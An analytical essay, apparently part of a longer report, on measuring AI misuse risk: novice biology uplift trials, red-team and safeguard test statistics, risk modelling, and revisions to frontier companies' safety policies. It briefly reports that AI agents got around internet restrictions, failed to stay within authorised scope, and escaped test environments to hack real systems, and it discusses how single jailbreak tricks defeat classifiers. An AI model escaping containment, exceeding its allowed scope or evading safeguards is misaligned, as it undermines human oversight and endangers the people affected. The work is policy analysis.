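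The burden of proof and the reliance on good practice do carry over, and ONR thinks good practice is useful for security duties as well as safety. If one developer screens every biology request with a second model, a regulator can ask a competitor why it does not. If the competitor replies that its customers would find the screening slow, people can examine that answer without knowing the yearly probability of an attack. ONR acknowledges that the method is weakest when the technology is new, because few established practices exist and those few may not be good enough. An industry could also settle on a low standard and call it good practice. British regulators guard against this by deciding for themselves which practices count as good, and an AI regulator would need the expertise to do the same.

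## Whether residual misuse risk can be measured well enough

Setting a risk limit requires an estimate of the risk, and so does deciding when another safeguard is no longer worth adding, though comparing a developer's safeguards with its competitors' does not. Researchers have run experiments on how much models help people attempting misuse, and have tested how well safeguards hold. But the risk also depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success does, and for these researchers have little beyond judgement and a thin historical record.

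### Attempts and harm

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled one, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* David Manheim, a researcher it interviewed, says attacks are rare mostly because few people want to commit terrorism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that many malicious people have so far lacked only the ability, which a powerful model could give them.

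The historical record fits both views, because a few competent attempts could produce the same number of successful attacks as many nearly hopeless ones. If one attack succeeds every twenty years, there might be five attempts a year with a 1% chance each, or 500 a year with a 0.01% chance each. A model that added one percentage point to every attempt's chance of success would lead to one more successful attack every twenty years in the first case and five more every year in the second.

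The harm done by past attacks is also hard to establish. Transformer describes a British officer's plan in 1763 to give Native Americans blankets infected with smallpox. A hundred people died in Ohio Country that year, but it is still unclear how many of those deaths were due to the plan and how many to other outbreaks.

### How much a model helps a novice

The best evidence on uplift comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, where staff set goals but did not teach them how to reach those goals. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing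 a harmless virus) stood in for the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. People with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task.

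After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

The trial does not show a dangerous effect, but it is too small to exclude one. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect of using a model somewhere between a nine-point fall and a six-point rise in the percentage of people who complete the core tasks. In the invented example from earlier sections, the developer needed a stricter filter once a model added 0.4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and no filter was enough above 2 points. Those figures refer to a whole attack, so the comparison is loose, but the trial's margin of error is much wider than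 the differences that matter. Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%.

The result can also be read more reassuringly, because a model that multiplies a novice's chances by at most 2.62 adds very little when those chances are tiny. It would add less than 0.02 percentage points for a novice with a one-in-10,000 chance of completing an attack alone, and up to about 1.6 points for one with a 1% chance. This assumes that the estimate for a laboratory task applies to a whole attack, which nobody has tested.

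The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or might not help at all. It also cannot show what the best-prepared novice could do. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

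### What has changed since mid-2025

The models have improved since then, so the null result matters less if novices failed because the old models gave bad advice than if they lacked manual skill. To find out which, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing suitable DNA for one task, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the practical work. But only 29 people started the lab work with a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, as many as 41% succeeded at the practical stage, compared with 21% of the original 56.

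The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who choose correctly may also be better at laboratory work. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't show how much more.

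Nobody seems to have published a later randomised laboratory trial by November 2026. The newer studies mostly measure knowledge and planning, which are quicker and safer to test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and did related computer work, some for up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without (4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The models, like those in Active Site's trial, were mostly from mid-2025, so the difference in results comes more from the kind of task than from the date. A developer relying on the computer-based figure would conclude that its model was dangerous, but might conclude otherwise from the laboratory figure.

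Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without a model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used one. The researchers confirmed material uplift, meaning uplift that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). They recommend fixing such criteria beforehand so that a developer cannot choose a convenient comparison later.

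Requiring statistical significance lets a developer treat a study that was too small as reassuring. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If a model were considered safe unless the result was significant, one that doubled those odds would therefore pass about two times in three.

Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection ran a small planning trial in which novices using Beam produced lower-scoring plans than novices using a competitor's model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and covers a single pathogen, and that the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. A comparison with Kimi K3 also does not show how dangerous either model is.

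Better trials are possible but slow. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on one leading set of biology test questions, according to a co-author's post published by METR (2026). Four people worked on it for more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the co-author proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests. Trials of whether models help expert teams design new weapons would be considerably harder to run, even though those teams could do the most damage.

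### What safeguard tests can and cannot measure

Active Site's trial measured how much help the models could give with their safety classifiers switched off. To find out how much help an attacker would get with safeguards on, developers hire red teams or run bug bounties, which offer outsiders a prize for breaking the safeguards. Both measure how much effort it takes to break through and what share of attempts the safeguards stop.

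Neither number gives the chance that a real attacker succeeds, because that depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets past a filter. Somebody who gives up after ten attempts has a 1% chance of getting help, while somebody who makes a thousand has a 63% chance. A developer would have to enter a different probability in the risk model for each person, even though the filter is the same. Testers can measure how often the filter fails, but not how many people will make a thousand attempts.

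Clymer and colleagues' formula has a separate term for the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. A bounty that runs for a month without a winner shows that those contestants, for that prize, failed within a month. The chance of success after a year must be extrapolated, and it matters most for the determined attackers whom developers have most reason to fear. RAND (2026), in announcing a report on defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, accepts that determined actors with enough resources can work around barriers. It recommends adding ways to detect them, such as sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Tests may also overstate the risk, since professional testers are probably better at breaking safeguards than most would-be attackers.

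The share of attempts stopped is also easy to misread because a single trick may work on many requests. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and an attacker needs ten answers, one trick may unlock all ten, so the attacker's chance may be closer to 1%. It would be effectively zero only if each request succeeded or failed independently. Once testers find such a trick, the developer will normally fix it, so the test result no longer describes the current filter.

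Ordinary users also offer some evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the safeguards. But they were answering test questions, and a safeguard that allows a hard virology question may still block an explicit request for help with a weapon.

### Putting the whole chain together

The most developed attempt to combine these terms is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which describes nine models of cyberattacks built by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model specifies an attacker, a target and a method, such as moderately skilled criminals using ransomware against a small company. The researchers divide the attack into steps. They first estimate how many attackers there would be without AI, how many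 attempts they would make, how likely they would be to complete each step and how much damage they would do.

They then ask how AI changes each figure. No test measures this directly, so they ask experts to judge it from a model's score on standard hacking exercises. For example, experts estimate how likely these criminals would be to complete a step if their model could solve exercises up to a certain difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a range for each question in one scenario, discussed their disagreements and answered again. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the researchers used language models instead of experts for the other scenarios. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range and combines the values into a yearly damage figure, which produces a spread of possible damage.

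The spread gets much wider for models better than today's, and SaferAI warns against using its figures directly for decisions. It has yet to check them against real incidents. It also assumes that the quantities are independent, so that an error in one says nothing about errors in the others. That assumption can make a large difference. Take five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of three either way:

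| Errors in the five quantities | 95% range around the median | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 times lower to 12 times higher | 2.2 times the median |
| All in the same direction | 243 times lower to 243 times higher | 51 times the median |

The calculation uses lognormal distributions, a common choice for quantities whose estimates can be off by a multiple. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows. Experts who underestimate how much AI helps attackers at one step will probably underestimate it at the others. A profitable kind of attack also attracts more attempts, although it gives defenders more reason to respond. The last column matters for any limit stated in expected deaths, because two analysts could agree on the median and every individual range and still disagree about expected harm by a factor of more than 20.

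One critic of SaferAI's approach would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they can then allow for such interactions. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked about the total may each imagine a different scenario. The researchers also point to nuclear power. The first probabilistic study of reactor safety, in 1975, was heavily criticised, but it correctly identified small failures as a major source of risk four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

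Expert judgement has had one good test in this field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, predicting 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. The groups were small, but the result is discouraging for a method that relies on specialists to estimate the chance of completing each step.

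The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3%. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. After learning the trial's results, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates were also much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so the closer agreement may not mean the estimates were accurate.

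### What a record without attacks proves

If developers can't calculate the risk reliably, they might hope to infer it from the absence of attacks. Suppose attacks happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The probability of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the usual 95% upper bound:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

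After three years without an attack, the upper bound on the rate is one attack a year, and almost nobody believes the rate is higher than that. Confirming a rate below one in 100 a year, the rate left by the stricter filter in the invented example, would take 300 years without an attack. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

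Aircraft engineers can shorten the wait by adding up the hours flown by a whole fleet. AI developers gain less from combining their records because they all face the same pool of attackers. If ten developers each go three years without an attack, they have 30 developer-years of evidence. That puts the average rate at no more than one attack per developer every ten years, which could still mean one attack a year across all ten.

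A record without attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Three years without an attack are almost as likely if attacks come every 20 years on average (86%) as if they come every 10,000 (nearly 100%). An attack in that time would be much stronger evidence, because it is hundreds of times more likely at the higher rate. We can therefore learn from the record that the risk was too high, but only after people have died.

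The same formula applies to safeguard tests, with attempts in place of years. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the upper bound on the chance that any one attempt succeeds is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A test with no successful attempts therefore offers little assurance against an attacker as persistent as the testers.

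### Kasirzadeh's measurement problems

Even with more data, developers would still have to decide what their tests are evidence of. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) borrows the measurement model from the social sciences, where researchers use it to infer something they cannot observe from things they can. She treats a safety framework as such a model, which developers use to infer a level of catastrophic risk from test results. The inference is valid if the level reflects the real risk, and reliable if different assessors would reach the same level. She applied this approach to the first version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten, and found six problems.

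Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe covered devastation caused directly by one AI model. It could therefore miss attacks that combine several models, each harmless alone, and harm to which a model contributes indirectly through a long chain of causes. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could consult several models at once, which shows how natural it is to combine them.

Kasirzadeh also objects that Anthropic left its higher safety levels open-ended and did not rigorously justify its numerical thresholds. A developer can fix both by writing a better document, though a more precise threshold is not necessarily more valid. Her criticism of red-teaming is harder to answer. She argues that any assessment can rely only so far on failed attempts to misuse a model, because they show only that particular people did not find a way.

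Kasirzadeh also raises the problem of accountability, especially for false negatives, where a developer classifies a dangerous model as safe. Customers soon complain if a developer classifies a safe model as dangerous, but a false negative may never come to light, as the formula for a clean record shows, so developers get almost no corrective feedback on the more dangerous mistake. Kasirzadeh wants developers to revise their frameworks with a wider range of experts, supplement them with other methods and place them within regulation. Regulation could hold someone accountable for a false negative, but it would not by itself make false negatives easier to detect.

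### Which standard suffers from which error

Misjudging the overall level of risk, for example by undercounting attackers tenfold, undermines a numerical risk limit most. Under cost-benefit optimisation, the same error does not change how two filters rank against the same attackers. It affects only the decision whether to buy more protection.

Errors in measuring how well safeguards work are worse for a developer that optimises, because it compares many options and picks the one that looks best, which is often one whose tests overstated how well it works. Suppose a developer tests five equally good safeguards, and each result is typically off by about 30%. The safeguard with the best result will, on average, look about 35% better than it is. A developer that has to install a prescribed set of safeguards avoids this error, though whoever prescribed the set may have made it.

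Random noise matters most near a limit. If one extra success in a small trial moves a model across a capability threshold, the developer's obligations change completely. A developer using cost-benefit optimisation would make only a small adjustment in response to the same result. Its decisions would be less erratic, but small errors in the same direction could add up to a large one without anybody being forced to stop and check.

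Both standards fail if an attack follows a route nobody has imagined. A threshold based on a general ability, such as solving difficult problems in virology, gives some protection here because it does not depend on a particular scenario.

On this evidence, compliance with a limit of one in 10,000 a year for catastrophic misuse would be almost impossible to verify. Developers can measure capabilities and the effort needed to break safeguards much better than expected deaths, which supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for capability thresholds. The evidence offers weaker support for continuing cost-benefit optimisation, because developers can compare similar safeguards but usually cannot show that the remaining risk is worth accepting.

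### Precaution, margins and better evidence

Precaution can mean requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. With risks this rare, the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because neither side can meet it. A developer cannot assemble a long enough record to prove that the rate is below one in 10,000, and a regulator cannot prove that it is higher until an attack happens. A workable precautionary rule has to require something people can demonstrate within months, such as how long a skilled team needs to break the safeguards.

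A more modest option is a safety margin, which requires the upper end of the developer's estimate to stay below the limit, as in the Berkeley proposals. The limit in the invented example is 20 expected deaths a year. If the estimate could be 12 times too low, as with the independent errors in the table, the median has to be below about 1.7 deaths. If it could be 243 times too low, the median has to be below 0.08. The stricter filter, at 10 deaths, fails either way. Margins work well when engineers know roughly how wrong their estimates might be, but here the required margin varies by a factor of 20 depending on an assumption about correlation that nobody has tested.

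Another response is to pay for better evidence, and decision theorists have a way to work out how much it is worth. If $U(a,\theta)$ is the value of choosing action $a$ when the true state of the world is $\theta$, perfect information is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right].$$

The first term is the expected result if the developer learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the best it can expect if it chooses now. Suppose a stricter filter blocks research that would save 20 lives a year. There is an equal chance that the model adds one percentage point to attackers' chances of success, in which case the filter prevents 40 deaths a year, or a tenth of a point, in which case it prevents 4. If the developer chooses now, it installs the filter, for an expected gain of 2 lives a year. If it learns the truth first,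 it installs the filter only in the more dangerous case, for an expected gain of 10. The information is therefore worth 8 lives a year, or $80 million at $10 million per life, which is far more than the $1.9 million a trial costs.

But a trial the size of Active Site's could not distinguish one percentage point from a tenth of a point, so it would not help with a decision that depends on that difference. It could more easily detect a large effect. If 25% of novices with models completed the tasks and only 5% of those without did, a trial of 150 people would very probably detect the difference. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said that a result like that would raise their median estimate of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer or a regulator could reasonably decide in advance to tighten safeguards if a trial found such an effect. A trial that did not find one would not show that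 the remaining risk was small.

The evidence also has to arrive in time. The post for METR recommends twice-yearly trials only where a developer can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model, and where the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. A result that arrives six months after a developer publishes a model's weights is too late to change that decision, so the developer would have to run the trial first or leave a margin wide enough to cover what the trial might have found.

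## What happened when AI companies set limits for themselves

AI companies began setting limits before anyone could measure the risk well. Anthropic published the first policy setting such limits in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's post for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies offer some evidence on whether a fixed limit binds a company, that is, makes it accept a disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided.

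### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of model capability to the protections each one required. If the company could not put the protections in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

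Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, in which it admits to several shortfalls during the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one domain the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this created much risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, doubled the interval between tests to six months, because rushed tests were worse, and dropped the fixed safety margin. In both cases the company changed a rule after failing to meet it. Its reasons were sensible, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had changed the rules for those reasons or because they were inconvenient.

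Version 2.0 also widened the exception for competitors. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would have to press the US government for regulation.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves against whom the next level, ASL-3, had to protect a model's weights. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time the following week, so although the reasoning is plausible, the company had relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

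Even so, the activation is the best evidence that a self-set limit can constrain a company. Under the policy, doubt about the model's safety was enough to require expensive safeguards. The limit had also given Anthropic a reason to prepare. Seven months before the activation, it had published a plan for four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers, slower monitoring for what the classifiers miss, and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. But these safeguards allowed the launch to go ahead, so the episode did not show whether Anthropic would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

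### The 2026 rewrite

The next thresholds would have been much harder to meet, and they created the pressure on the company's judgements that Karnofsky describes. One of them, for automated AI research, is more about models acting on their own than about misuse. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more distant one.

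Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

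The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to keep its safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could help skilled teams make new weapons, it promises to extend those protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go further, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal such a model reliably, but it does not commit to doing this alone.

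Anthropic's remaining commitment on misuse therefore sets minimum safeguards but no maximum level of risk. If attackers got better at beating classifiers, Anthropic could keep its promise by running classifiers as robust as the original ones, even as the residual risk rose. It expects to do better than that. Above this minimum, the policy resembles continuing optimisation. Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work and, every three to six months, a risk report in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

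The policy still provides for delays if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor can show its own risks are contained. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model could give dangerous help with biological weapons without triggering either promise. For such a model, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, which does not require a delay.

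Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. They suggest that the company may no longer consider those risks likely to be catastrophic.

### A biological threshold that moved

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made it explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 changed the arrangements for outside review, and version 3.4, effective 8 July, changed the scope and handling of risk reports. The most important change for misuse came with version 3.3 in May, which rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons:

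| | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much the model helps | Significantly | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to release |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
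| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is stricter about harm, since the weapon only has to be as harmful as COVID-19, and it adds a fixed baseline. But the model now has to do much more to cross the threshold. Under the February wording, a model crossed it by giving an expert team significant help with a sufficiently destructive weapon. Since May, the model has had to stand in for a scarce specialist through the whole process.

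Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but the company rewrote the threshold while developing the models the threshold would apply to, which setting limits in advance is supposed to prevent. By contrast, the wording of the threshold for help to novices did not change from version 3.0 to version 3.4.

Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Frequent revision addresses the complaint that limits go out of date, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, but a government or a competitor can hardly rely on a limit that may change within two months.

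### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but became more positive after studying it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought intense scrutiny, and they doubt that disclosing high risk in a risk report would bring as much. They also fear that companies that copied the original policy will weaken their own without disclosing more in return.

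They think a company that blames a collective-action problem should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made more promises on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

In its favour, Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. It also now has to explain its decisions about some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund say no other leading company does this in a structured way.

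Defenders of the rewrite compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its commitment, paused and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk. The defenders think it was better to drop the commitment and explain why.

This comparison depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If they are right, the commitment would have stopped few dangerous releases directly. It may still have been useful. Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 requirement with getting the classifiers built, and a requirement with no penalty might not have achieved that.

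### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Several critics who replied to Karnofsky's explanation of the rewrite thought so. One recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another says that people made career decisions based on the commitment. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the rule linking dangerous capabilities to a pause.

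Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says his writing had always discussed exceptions for competitors, and that he had hoped the policies would lead to regulation more than to voluntary pauses. He expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. A defender of the original policy says its text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. One critic replies that a company has not committed itself to a condition if its leaders can change it at any time.

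The exception for competitors is a weak defence because Anthropic did not use it, although it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic instead amended the policy, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This broke no rule, since the company had always been free to amend the policy. But its public description of the policy had led people to expect more, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct them.

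In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says newer promises are weakening in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. By his account, the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei (2026) promises more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this.

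### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly links safeguards to "critical capability levels". Both companies, like Anthropic, have left themselves room to respond to competitors:

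| Policy | How competitors can affect the company's safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | It adopts the strongest measures only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too |
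| OpenAI (April 2025) | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. Before making an adjustment, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

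The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it sounds. In the earlier example of two companies with strict filters, once one company has dropped its filter, the other can loosen its own and add almost nothing to overall risk. OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards, as long as they remained more protective than the competitor's.

Company policies also fall well short of established practice in risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them, and the highest score was 34%, the median 18% and the lowest 8%. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a brief policy could score badly. But vague policies make it hard to tell whether limits constrain companies, because a company can comply with them without changing much.

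OpenAI's policy got a harder test in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and had paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

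This episode mainly concerns misuse, and the threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. But even the highest threshold in the policy did not prevent the model's release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Holding models back without a binding limit

Companies have also shown restraint when no published limit appears to have required it. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Both decisions were about containing models acting on their own.

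Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November 2026, only some of which concerned misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

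The six-week delay was a separate decision from the pause on general release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a delay in training the next generation of models, to improve their alignment and make their weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports the two separately.

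| Episode | Main concern | Did a published limit require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Misuse, including theft of weights | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September 2026 | Misuse | Yes, though OpenAI judged what was adequate |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Containment | None reported |
| Anthropic pauses general release, announced November 2026 | Misuse | None reported |
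| Anthropic restricts internal use of a model, announced November 2026 | Mainly containment | None reported |
| Anthropic delays training, announced November 2026 | Theft of weights and alignment | None reported |

The pause on general release is the most relevant of these to the case for continuing optimisation. Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, as supporters of optimisation would expect from a company that takes the risk seriously. But as Amodei describes it, the decision also resembles a capability threshold, since more capable models need better classifiers before general release. The difference is that Anthropic can change this standard whenever it likes and decides for itself when it has met it.

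Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that outsiders cannot verify the training delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, presenting it as a business risk. It also kept releasing products, including two updated models ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

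It is hard to tell how damaging these delays were. Amodei calls them costly, and according to Tech Trenches he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Yet the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delays, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed.

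Companies may also restrain themselves more readily when they can see a problem. OpenAI acted after its models misbehaved in tests and training, and after a summer when, according to Johnson, models from several companies escaped their test environments and sometimes hacked into real systems. But if a filter misses a would-be bioterrorist, the company may see no sign of it. Anthropic's pause on general release is more encouraging in this respect, because the company found the fault in the classifiers themselves.

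### Why limits set by law could work differently

A company that cares only about its own costs will keep a limit it has set for itself if

$$C < K,$$

where $C$ is the cost of complying and $K$ the cost of dropping the limit. Suppose that better classifiers would cost $200 million, a six-month pause would cost $5 billion, and abandoning either requirement would cost $1 billion in lost trust. The company builds the classifiers and drops the commitment to pause. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's record follows the same pattern: it added safeguards when that let it keep going, and gave up its commitment to pause before the commitment could stop it.

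A law would raise $K$, because the company could not rewrite it alone and could be fined or ordered to withdraw the model for breaking it. If the law also applied to competitors, it would lower $C$, because fewer customers would leave during a pause. If $4 billion of the $5 billion came from customers moving to competitors, a pause that applied to everyone would cost the company only $1 billion. A modest fine on top of the lost trust would then be enough to make the company comply.

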